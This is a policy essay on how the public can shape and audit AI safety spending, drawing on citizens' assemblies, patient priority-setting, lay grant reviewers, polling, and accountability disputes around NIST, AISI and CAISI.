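Organisers of a citizens' assembly pick members of the public at random instead of relying on volunteers, and usually adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations.

French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. Forty citizens produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jurors wanted strong legislation, but also called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland".

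Neither group divided up a safety budget, though an assembly could. A government could give 40 people three costed plans for spending £10 million, let supporters and critics of each plan question one another, and ask the members to choose. Whoever wrote the plans and invited the witnesses would have a lot of influence. EPFL, the Swiss technical university that ran the 2025 assembly with the University of Geneva, does AI research, so it would have a conflict of interest if it ran an assembly on how much to spend on that research.

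Small assemblies can also miss the people who know most about a harm. Suppose 2 per cent of the population has lost money to AI-assisted fraud. If the organisers choose 40 people purely at random, the chance that none of them is a victim is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

With 24 people it is about 0.62. The organisers can reserve places for victims only if they already know that fraud is one of the harms to discuss.

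In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent assembly on AI and society. The report came out of a stakeholder meeting in March 2026, according to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*, so the demand came from people who were already involved. A public petition for an assembly with binding recommendations closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. The low count suggests that ministers can ignore the idea without much risk, though it is a poor measure of public interest in AI.

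An assembly is also one of the few ways a shopkeeper in Nairobi could be heard. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several ways to organise one across borders, such as a series of local discussions in many countries. British officials could learn from such an assembly which harms worry people abroad, although nobody could make them fund work on those harms.

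### Patients who rank research questions

Health research has much more experience of giving the public a say than AI research does. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit founded in 2003, brings patients, carers and health professionals together in partnerships to rank the questions that research should answer. It has helped to run more than 200 of these partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

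A partnership first surveys patients and professionals about what they would like research to find out. It sorts the replies into a list of 40 to 70 questions. After checking that existing research hasn't already answered them, it uses a second survey to narrow the list to 20 or 30. At a final workshop, small groups rank the questions, change members and rank them again until they agree on a top ten.

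Patients and clinicians seem to want different research from what they get. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with British trials registered over roughly the same years. Drugs (including vaccines) made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial ones. Treatments such as exercise, talking therapy and education made up 59 per cent of those in the priorities but less than 3 per cent of those in commercial trials. The asthma partnership asked about breathing exercises, a question that a leading lung researcher said would otherwise never have come up, and a funder then paid for a trial.

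A list of research priorities makes a difference only if funders use it. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, interviewed 20 people who knew 25 partnerships between them. Funders treated the lists as one influence among many. The partnership on Lyme disease couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities. At the time, Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many top-ten topics had received funding. Jessa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*, found that the large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States still don't appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities. One British funder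 has done more than most by inviting applications to answer any James Lind question.

AISI could use the same method for harms that people already suffer. For fraud, victims would take the place of patients, and the bank staff who deal with them would replace clinicians. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* describes a rule that a partnership can't take commercial funding, and AISI could copy that too. The method is less suited to catastrophes, because nobody has lived through one that AI caused. The nearest equivalent to clinicians might be the engineers who would restore a power grid after an attack, or the doctors who would treat people in an engineered pandemic.

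### Patients who vote on grants

The US Defense Department gives lay people a vote when it reviews applications for medical research funding. Its Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP) fund research on diseases and injuries that Congress names, and patients, relatives and carers sit on the review panels. More than 2,000 of these "consumer reviewers" have served since 1995, according to CDMRP. Congress appropriated $370 million for one of the programmes in fiscal 2022. ACMF's *Consumer Participation on Scientific Review Panels* (2022) describes how the consumer reviewer for that programme helped choose who received the money, as a full voting member alongside the scientists.

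CDMRP's *Consumer Reviewer Nomination Form* (2026) requires a high-school diploma but not a degree. Reviewers must agree to represent everyone with the condition, not just themselves. A contractor recruits, trains and pays them, and they sign a confidentiality agreement before a one- or two-day meeting. An AI safety panel would need a similar agreement if applications described weaknesses in unreleased models.

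A few lay votes won't often change whether a proposal is funded. Suppose ten scientists and two fraud victims score a proposal out of ten. If the scientists give it an average of 6 and the victims both give it 9, the overall average rises to 6.5, which matters only if the proposal is close to the cut-off. Lay members have more influence on a board that sets priorities before anyone has written a proposal, but they are scarce there too. One CDMRP programme panel lists a single consumer, a retired army captain with a doctorate. At least five of the seven people on the Alignment Project's advisory board are researchers.

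### How disease campaigns moved the money

Affected people can also organise and lobby. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best examined American research spending on 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations gained millions of dollars more than those with weaker ones, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. The number of large non-profits that campaign on diseases grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

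Politicians had seen research as a benefit to the whole population, but the campaigns also led them to see the patients with each disease as its beneficiaries. Funding then depended partly on whether those patients seemed to deserve it. Lung cancer and liver disease lost out because of stigma, and pancreatic cancer because its patients often died before they could campaign. When other groups saw how much AIDS research received, they complained that their own diseases got fewer "dollars per death", and politicians pressed officials to match spending more closely to the number of deaths from each disease.

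Best found in *Illnesses as Interests* that, overall, money moved away from diseases that mainly affect women and racial minorities. But one campaign's success tended to help the others rather than simply take money from them, and Best (2019) adds in *Budget Battles* that campaigns did best while the total medical research budget was growing.

AI safety could easily follow the same pattern. A parent whose child came to harm after talking to a chatbot can testify before a committee, and legislators will remember her. A man may never find out that an AI system wrongly rejected his loan application. Future victims of a catastrophe can't campaign at all, and a rule that based funding on deaths so far would give nothing to research on catastrophes.

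### Whom the public trusts

Polls are another way to hear from people who don't organise, but the answers depend heavily on the question, and some sponsors have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute, which published the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), campaigns for stronger AI rules. Fathom, which published *AI Governance*, promotes independent verification organisations. The other polls here come from Gallup, Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) and three RAND researchers, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026).

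| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Government-led or company-led safety standards? | Government 62 per cent, companies 24 |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Americans; its summary gives no sample size or exact wording | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71 per cent, tech companies 61, federal agencies 51, elected officials 37 |
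| Gallup | Americans | Who should make AI safety rules? | US government 54 per cent, companies together 53, each company for itself 16 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | How confident are you that the government can regulate AI effectively, and that companies will develop and use it responsibly? | Little or no confidence in government 67 per cent, in companies 59 |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 US adults | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems? | "None of the above" was the most popular single answer; partnerships led the real options |

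Government polls well when companies are the only alternative, but badly when experts are also an option. Fathom found that most people trusted tech companies, while Pew Research Center found that most had little confidence in them, so neither figure should carry much weight alone. Confidence in government also changes with the party in power. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. People who distrust the current ministers may still want ministers to direct the funding.

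*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens in seven countries outside the United States tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, reports find* describes Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 84 per cent of respondents in Britain feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

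In the Gallup poll, 72 per cent of Americans said that independent experts should conduct safety tests, but that doesn't tell us who should appoint the experts. Evaluators hired by a developer and evaluators assigned by a public fund can both call themselves independent experts, yet they have very different reasons to be strict. People can want experts to run the tests and still want elected representatives to decide who appoints them, just as a patient can want a surgeon to operate on her and Parliament to decide who licenses surgeons.

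Some evidence suggests that most people are happy for experts to test AI systems and for a public authority to act on the results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and that 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk.

### Do lay people know enough?

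A fraud victim who can't tell whether a new way of monitoring AI agents will work can still serve on the panel if its members divide the work. *From inclusion to independence* describes the usual division in medicine, where scientists judge whether a study is sound and lay reviewers judge how much it matters to the public.

In a pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, experts reviewed research proposals, and then a committee of community members who had taken an intensive course on peer review looked at them again. As a result, the university funded nine projects that the usual process would have passed over, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Lay reviewers can therefore change which projects get funded without lowering the scientific standard, though the pilot didn't establish that the nine projects were better than the ones they replaced.

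This division between lay reviewers and experts works less well when a project's importance depends on a technical question. Research on losing control of AI, for example, matters a great deal if that could really happen, but a lay reviewer has to rely on experts who disagree about whether it could. She can still ask them what evidence would change their minds, a question that specialists who share the same assumptions may not think to ask each other.

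### Who gets to speak for the public?

Organised groups can present their own interests as everyone's. The Defense Department's programmes accept lay reviewers only if an advocacy organisation recommends them, so a patient who disagrees with the main charity for her disease may be unable to become a reviewer. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science* found that groups that lobbied on rare diseases also tended to have more political support. In AI, a charity for fraud victims might take donations from a bank or an AI developer, each of which would like the other to pay for fraud prevention.

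Excluding organised groups would make this worse, because most of the remaining comments would come from companies. Some groups also draw attention to people whom officials have neglected, as AIDS activists did after the American government's weak early response. A public body can let these groups give evidence, require them to disclose their donors, and fill at least half of the lay seats by lottery. The lottery could draw from people who have reported a particular harm to the police or a regulator, so those chosen would know something about that harm without owing their place to a campaign.

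### Fraud now or catastrophe later?

Work on the harms people already suffer competes for the same budget as work on the catastrophes some experts fear. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophe puts an agenda developers defined ahead of known and more common harms. They point to the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a loss of control would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. If AI helped criminals steal $900 from each of two million people, the loss would total $1.8 billion, but fraud isn't on that list.

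The main reply is that a society can recover from fraud and learn from it, but may not recover from an engineered pandemic. Banks and police forces already have reasons to fight fraud, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to prevent a disaster that may never come. These are good reasons to spend public money on catastrophic risks, but they don't determine what share of it should go there.

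An attempt to calculate the right share shows why people disagree. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a harm, $L$ the loss if it happens and $r$ the fraction by which a project reduces the chance or the loss. The project then saves an expected

$$p \times L \times r$$

each year. Suppose fraud is certain to cost Britain £1 billion a year and a £1 million project would cut that by 1 per cent, saving £10 million. A second £1 million project would cut the chance of a £10 trillion global catastrophe by a thousandth of its current level. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, this project also saves £10 million. If it is 1 per cent, the project saves £100 million, and if it is 0.01 per cent, only £1 million.

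Two honest experts could easily differ by that much, so neither can settle the question for everyone else. The answer also depends on who should be represented. If Britain counted only its own citizens' losses, most of the £10 trillion would not count, and fraud would look far more urgent. Legislators or a citizens' assembly can decide whose losses count, then ask experts to publish the probabilities they used.

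The public seems to share concerns from both sides of this dispute. In the Fathom poll, 90 per cent called child safety very important, and 83 per cent supported slowing the development of human-level AI until people understood the risks better. Some research also helps with both kinds of harm. A better way to stop a model from obeying criminals could prevent a fraud or a biological attack, although it would do nothing about a biased hiring system.

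Best's finding about growing budgets suggests that the dispute will be easier to settle at AISI, which is about to get more money, than at CAISI, whose budget has barely grown. CAISI would have to take money for bias tests from its tests for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

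## How can those who spend the money be held to account?

A citizens' panel can ask AISI to study fraud before a decision is made, but accountability requires somebody to check afterwards whether AISI did so and be able to act if it didn't. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor has to answer to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* counts rewards as well as penalties, so a bigger budget could be one such consequence.

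Some familiar arrangements meet only part of this definition. In March 2026, for example, NIST briefed its outside advisory committee on CAISI's work, including quick tests of Chinese models and attacks on AI agents, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). The committee can question and criticise NIST, but it can't cut anyone's budget.

A developer has no general right to an explanation from AISI, but it can punish an unwelcome finding by refusing AISI access to its next model.

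### The records of one grant and one evaluation

The invented country's £10 million programme includes a £500,000 grant to a team that studies how to monitor AI agents. It also includes the £2 million contract with the testing firm that found an unreleased model could take over a small company's network.

| Step | Record for the grant | Record for the evaluation | Who can inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
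| Budget | The appropriation and its purpose | The same | Anyone |
| Priorities | The council's reasons, including the topics it turned down | The risks the agency chose to test, and why | Anyone |
| Selection | Scores, reviewers' interests, reasons for departing from the ranking | The bids and the reasons for the choice | Auditors see everything; the public sees the winners, the sums and the interests |
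| Work | Progress reports and payments | The test plan, the exact model version, and any access the developer refused | Auditors, and legislators with security clearance where necessary |
| Result | The paper, data and code, even if the method failed | The full report, the public version, and a log of every change between them | The public sees what is safe to publish; auditors compare the versions |
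| Use | Who tried the method, and what happened | The developer's reply and its decision on release | The legislature and any regulator |

The most useful records concern work that was not funded, finished or published, such as a proposal the council rejected or a test the firm abandoned. If the head of the agency logs the developer's request for a shorter public version, an auditor, unlike a reader of that version, can see whether she removed instructions that would help an attacker or a paragraph that would embarrass the company.

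### The letter to NIST in December 2023

Congress had a dispute over records like these before the American AI safety institute had begun work. On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, NIST staff told House Science Committee staff that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups. A spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, said there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then didn't mention the plan at a public meeting about the institute or at a later briefing for congressional staff, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report.

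On 14 December, Lucas, the senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren and four other members wrote to NIST to complain about the secrecy and the lack of a competition. They also thought AI safety groups often gave no evidence for their claims and disagreed on basic definitions, and they wanted NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* quotes their description of the field's findings as "often self-referential".

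The letter didn't name the two groups, but two unnamed people told Politico that one was RAND, a large think tank. RAND's senior staff had contributed heavily to the executive order that gave NIST this job, so if the sources were right, RAND would have been paid, without competition, to do some of it. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a particular interest in catastrophic risks. RAND might still have been the best candidate, and an open call for proposals would have given NIST a way to show that.

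A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. That is in some tension with the 2 November briefing, although telling Congress about an intention is not the same as making an award.

It isn't clear what became of the two planned awards. After a hearing in May 2024, Lucas asked in writing why the institute needed $50 million and why it had taken so long to publish its aims. Neither he nor Lofgren asked about the awards in their written questions. NIST (2024) answered that $40.1 million of the request was for the institute, including tests of models before release, and the rest was for its laboratories. Congress gave the institute $10 million but carried most budgets forward unchanged that year, so we can't learn much from the figure about the letter's effect.

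In September 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for research on AI evaluation through an existing grant programme. The money supported a different part of NIST's AI work, and NIST's announcement didn't connect it with the letter. That month Lucas and Lofgren also co-sponsored a bill to establish the institute in law, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). It would have required a yearly report on the institute's budget, goals and performance measures, and given staff and outsiders an anonymous way to report breaches of scientific integrity, but it had no rule on competition for grants. The committee passed the bill on 11 September, according to House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but it never became law.

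The committee obtained an explanation and delivered a judgement, but it's hard to identify a consequence. The letter may still have discouraged NIST from going ahead. Accountability often works through this kind of deterrence, which makes it difficult to measure.

### Hearings, auditors and requests for records

The advantage of an appropriations hearing is that the people asking the questions also decide next year's budget. British committees have less of this power, since the House of Commons has approved governments' spending plans almost unchanged for about a century. They can still bring out awkward facts, as when AISI's director disclosed at a committee hearing that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

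Written questions are a weaker tool. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how adequate the government considered current methods of modelling the risks of frontier AI. Narayan (2026) replied 13 days later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, and opened with a description of AISI's purpose.

Hearings also depend on witnesses who know the answer and give it. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (August 2026) accused Michael Kratsios of apparently misleading the committee about money that Congress had given to the National Science Foundation. It alleged that his White House office was absorbing hundreds of millions of dollars intended for research awards. This is one party's accusation, and an auditor who could follow the payments would be better able to settle it than another hearing.

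The main public auditors are the National Audit Office in Britain and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States. Both can examine an agency's files and report to the legislature. In December 2023 the GAO recommended that NIST ask American researchers who work with it but aren't its employees for details of their outside posts and research funding. NIST agreed. When Lucas asked the following year whether it had started, NIST had sought approval for the form it would use. The GAO was worried about foreign influence, but the same form could show that a researcher gets half her funding from an AI developer.

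Neither audit office seems to have published a full study of its country's AI institute by late 2026. One likely reason is that AISI spends less than 1 per cent of its department's budget, so an auditor trying to find large amounts of waste will look elsewhere. The National Audit Office's *Cross-government* lists a May 2026 guide for organisations that use AI, but how they use it is a separate matter from whether AISI tests it well.

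American legislators have mostly complained that CAISI has too little money. FedScoop reports that Lofgren would have supported Obernolte's proposal to raise its funding to $100 million a year. The complaint is reasonable, but a committee that campaigns for an agency may be slower to criticise it.

Conflict-of-interest rules work earlier, by making officials and reviewers declare their interests and step aside from some decisions. They also protect officials. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If CAISI had published a rule barring its head from cases involving a recent employer, outsiders could have judged whether Burns's background prevented him from doing the job.

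Freedom of information laws let anybody request records, and they cover both AISI and CAISI. They work better for grants than for evaluations, because officials can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm national security. Some grants aren't covered, because Parliament exempted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another public body that has funded AI safety research, when it created the agency in 2022.

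### When the results stop appearing

Published results let people judge an agency without its permission. In its first report on AI trends, AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Anyone can compare that estimate with what later models do.

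In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, found that in November the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

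An informal reporting line makes it harder to work out whom to question. The Senate must approve NIST's director, and it confirmed the current one, Arvind Raman, in May 2026, according to House Science Committee (2026). Suppose a White House official asks CAISI's staff to drop a test. The committee could summon Raman, but he might know nothing about it, and there might be no document to request. How well NIST protects the institute from political pressure has turned out to depend a good deal on who is in power. When Biden's officials appointed the institute's first leaders in 2024, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury told VentureBeat that she was glad it was part of NIST, because NIST's staff were not "at the whims of whoever is in power".

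### Should the money be protected from Congress?

NIST's experience in 2024 illustrates the case for a protected income. Congress passed that year's budget months late and cut NIST's research account by $33 million, not counting projects that Congress itself had chosen. By then NIST had to find savings in money it hadn't yet committed. It planned to take $12.3 million from grants and similar awards, including the $3.8 million for the tenth and final year of a university centre on forensic statistics. NIST said the cut had nothing to do with the centre's performance. Elected representatives had controlled the total, as they should, but which projects lost money depended partly on which ones NIST had already paid.

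Congress can legally protect an agency from having to depend on yearly appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its director requests what he considers reasonably necessary, up to a limit Congress set by law. Trade groups for lenders sued, arguing that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that public money can be spent only under an appropriation made by law.

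In May 2024, the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it, so it need not be annual. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the decision let Congress create agencies that escape its control over spending. A lasting AI levy with a stated purpose and a limit would probably pass the majority's test.

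An agency that depends on yearly appropriations runs out of money unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to renew its funding. If it had a standing source of income instead, both chambers would have to vote to stop the money, and either the president would have to agree or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. An agency that wasted its money could therefore keep its funding for years because one chamber did not vote to end it.

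The Bureau's later history suggests the protection is also weaker than it looks. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau wouldn't take its next payment. That July, Congress cut the limit on the Bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Protected income is not much use to an agency whose head doesn't want to spend it, and a commerce secretary could choose such a head for CAISI.

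A legislature could compromise by setting a capped income for five or six years. The law would then expire unless legislators renewed it, as the 2024 bill would have done after six years. Because that is longer than a presidential term, it would provide some of the continuity Obernolte wants. He called it "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The legislature could also require an audit a year before the expiry date, so that legislators wouldn't have to rely only on the agency's own account when voting on renewal.

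### What the public can't see

Publishing an evaluation in full can be dangerous. If a report explains exactly how a model broke into a hospital's network, criminals can use it. Full publication may also reveal a developer's trade secrets about how it trained the model. But it is easy to use either reason to withhold more than necessary, and the person who decides what is too sensitive to publish is often someone whom publication would embarrass.

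The agency can reduce the problem by letting some people see more than others. A cleared auditor would see everything, while the public would see which model the agency tested, what it tested for, the overall result, and the general reason for each omission. The agency could also set a date for publishing the rest, and do so before it knows the findings. Security researchers often set a similar deadline when they give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In Britain, someone would have to decide which members of Parliament could see the secret parts. The Intelligence and Security Committee has the clearance, but its work centres on the intelligence agencies.

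The agency can also deter later editing at little expense. On the day the evaluators finish, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code calculated from its text. Changing a single word produces a different code, so when the report comes out in 2035, anyone can check that it's the original. Until then, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful. It can't prove that the evaluators were honest when they wrote the report.

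Testers may also have to accept secrecy to get access. The 2024 bill would have barred every government body from regulating a company with information that the company had shared with NIST. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill. This protection might well have made developers more open with the testers, but an official who learned of a dangerous flaw that way couldn't have used the information to order a repair. I would not accept that trade for the most serious risks, because the public would be paying for findings that regulators couldn't use.

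### Ten years without a disaster

Even with every document in hand, a legislator can't see an accident that didn't happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, and that a safety programme would cut it to 1 per cent if it worked. That would be a superb result. The chance of ten quiet years would be

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \text{ without it}, \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \text{ with it}.$$

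A legislator who began with no idea whether the programme worked, and so gave it even odds, should be about 52.5 per cent confident after ten years without a catastrophe:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.904}{0.5 \times 0.904 + 0.5 \times 0.817} \approx 0.525.$$

She would need more than 200 years without a catastrophe to become 90 per cent confident that the programme halves the risk. A catastrophe in the first ten years would be stronger evidence, but it would only lower her confidence to about 34 per cent, since a programme that halves a risk still leaves half of it. Nobody should renew or abolish a safety budget based on this record alone.

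She has to judge the programme by things that happen more often. The obvious measures are all fairly easy to game, especially if the agency chooses its own, as the 2024 bill's reporting rule would have allowed.

One measure is the share of research findings that an independent team can reproduce. If the council knows that its budget depends on this share, it can raise the share by funding projects that confirm what everybody expects. A programme in which 18 of 20 findings can be reproduced could easily be worth less than one in which only ten can, but two of those change how developers train their models. An auditor can at least choose the findings to repeat at random and pay a team with no connection to the original researchers. She should also ask what anyone would do differently as a result of each finding.

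Another possible measure is the number of serious defects that evaluators find before a model's release. A low number can mean a safe model or a lazy evaluator, so the count doesn't reliably show how many accidents were prevented. Evaluators can raise it by counting one flaw as five, and a developer that wants an evaluator's goodwill can hand over an early version full of flaws it already knows about. A low count may also reflect secrecy. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, but CAISI could have found others that nobody published.

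A better figure is the number of defects the evaluators missed, which an auditor can estimate by hiring a second team. If the first team finds $n_1$ defects, the second finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Comparing the defects found by two independent teams gives an estimate of how many both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Say the first team finds 20 defects and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on the first team's list. The second team found half of the defects the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some defects are much harder to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. It will also be too low if the teams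 compare notes, so evaluators who want to look thorough could cheat by sharing their findings.

The third measure is how many of an evaluator's recommendations the developer adopts. An evaluator that gets nine out of ten adopted by recommending what the developer had already planned will look better than a stricter one that gets one difficult change out of four. Developers can also game the measure by accepting a recommendation and never fully carrying it out. Governments have the same trouble with their own auditors. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in May 2026, Emran Mian, the top civil servant in AISI's parent department, moved the delivery dates of five of the committee's recommendations on how government uses AI, citing limited resources and a reorganisation (Mian, 2026). Those may be good reasons, and the committee can see the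 delay because it had dates to compare. An evaluator should therefore attach a date to each recommendation and test afterwards whether the flaw is still there.
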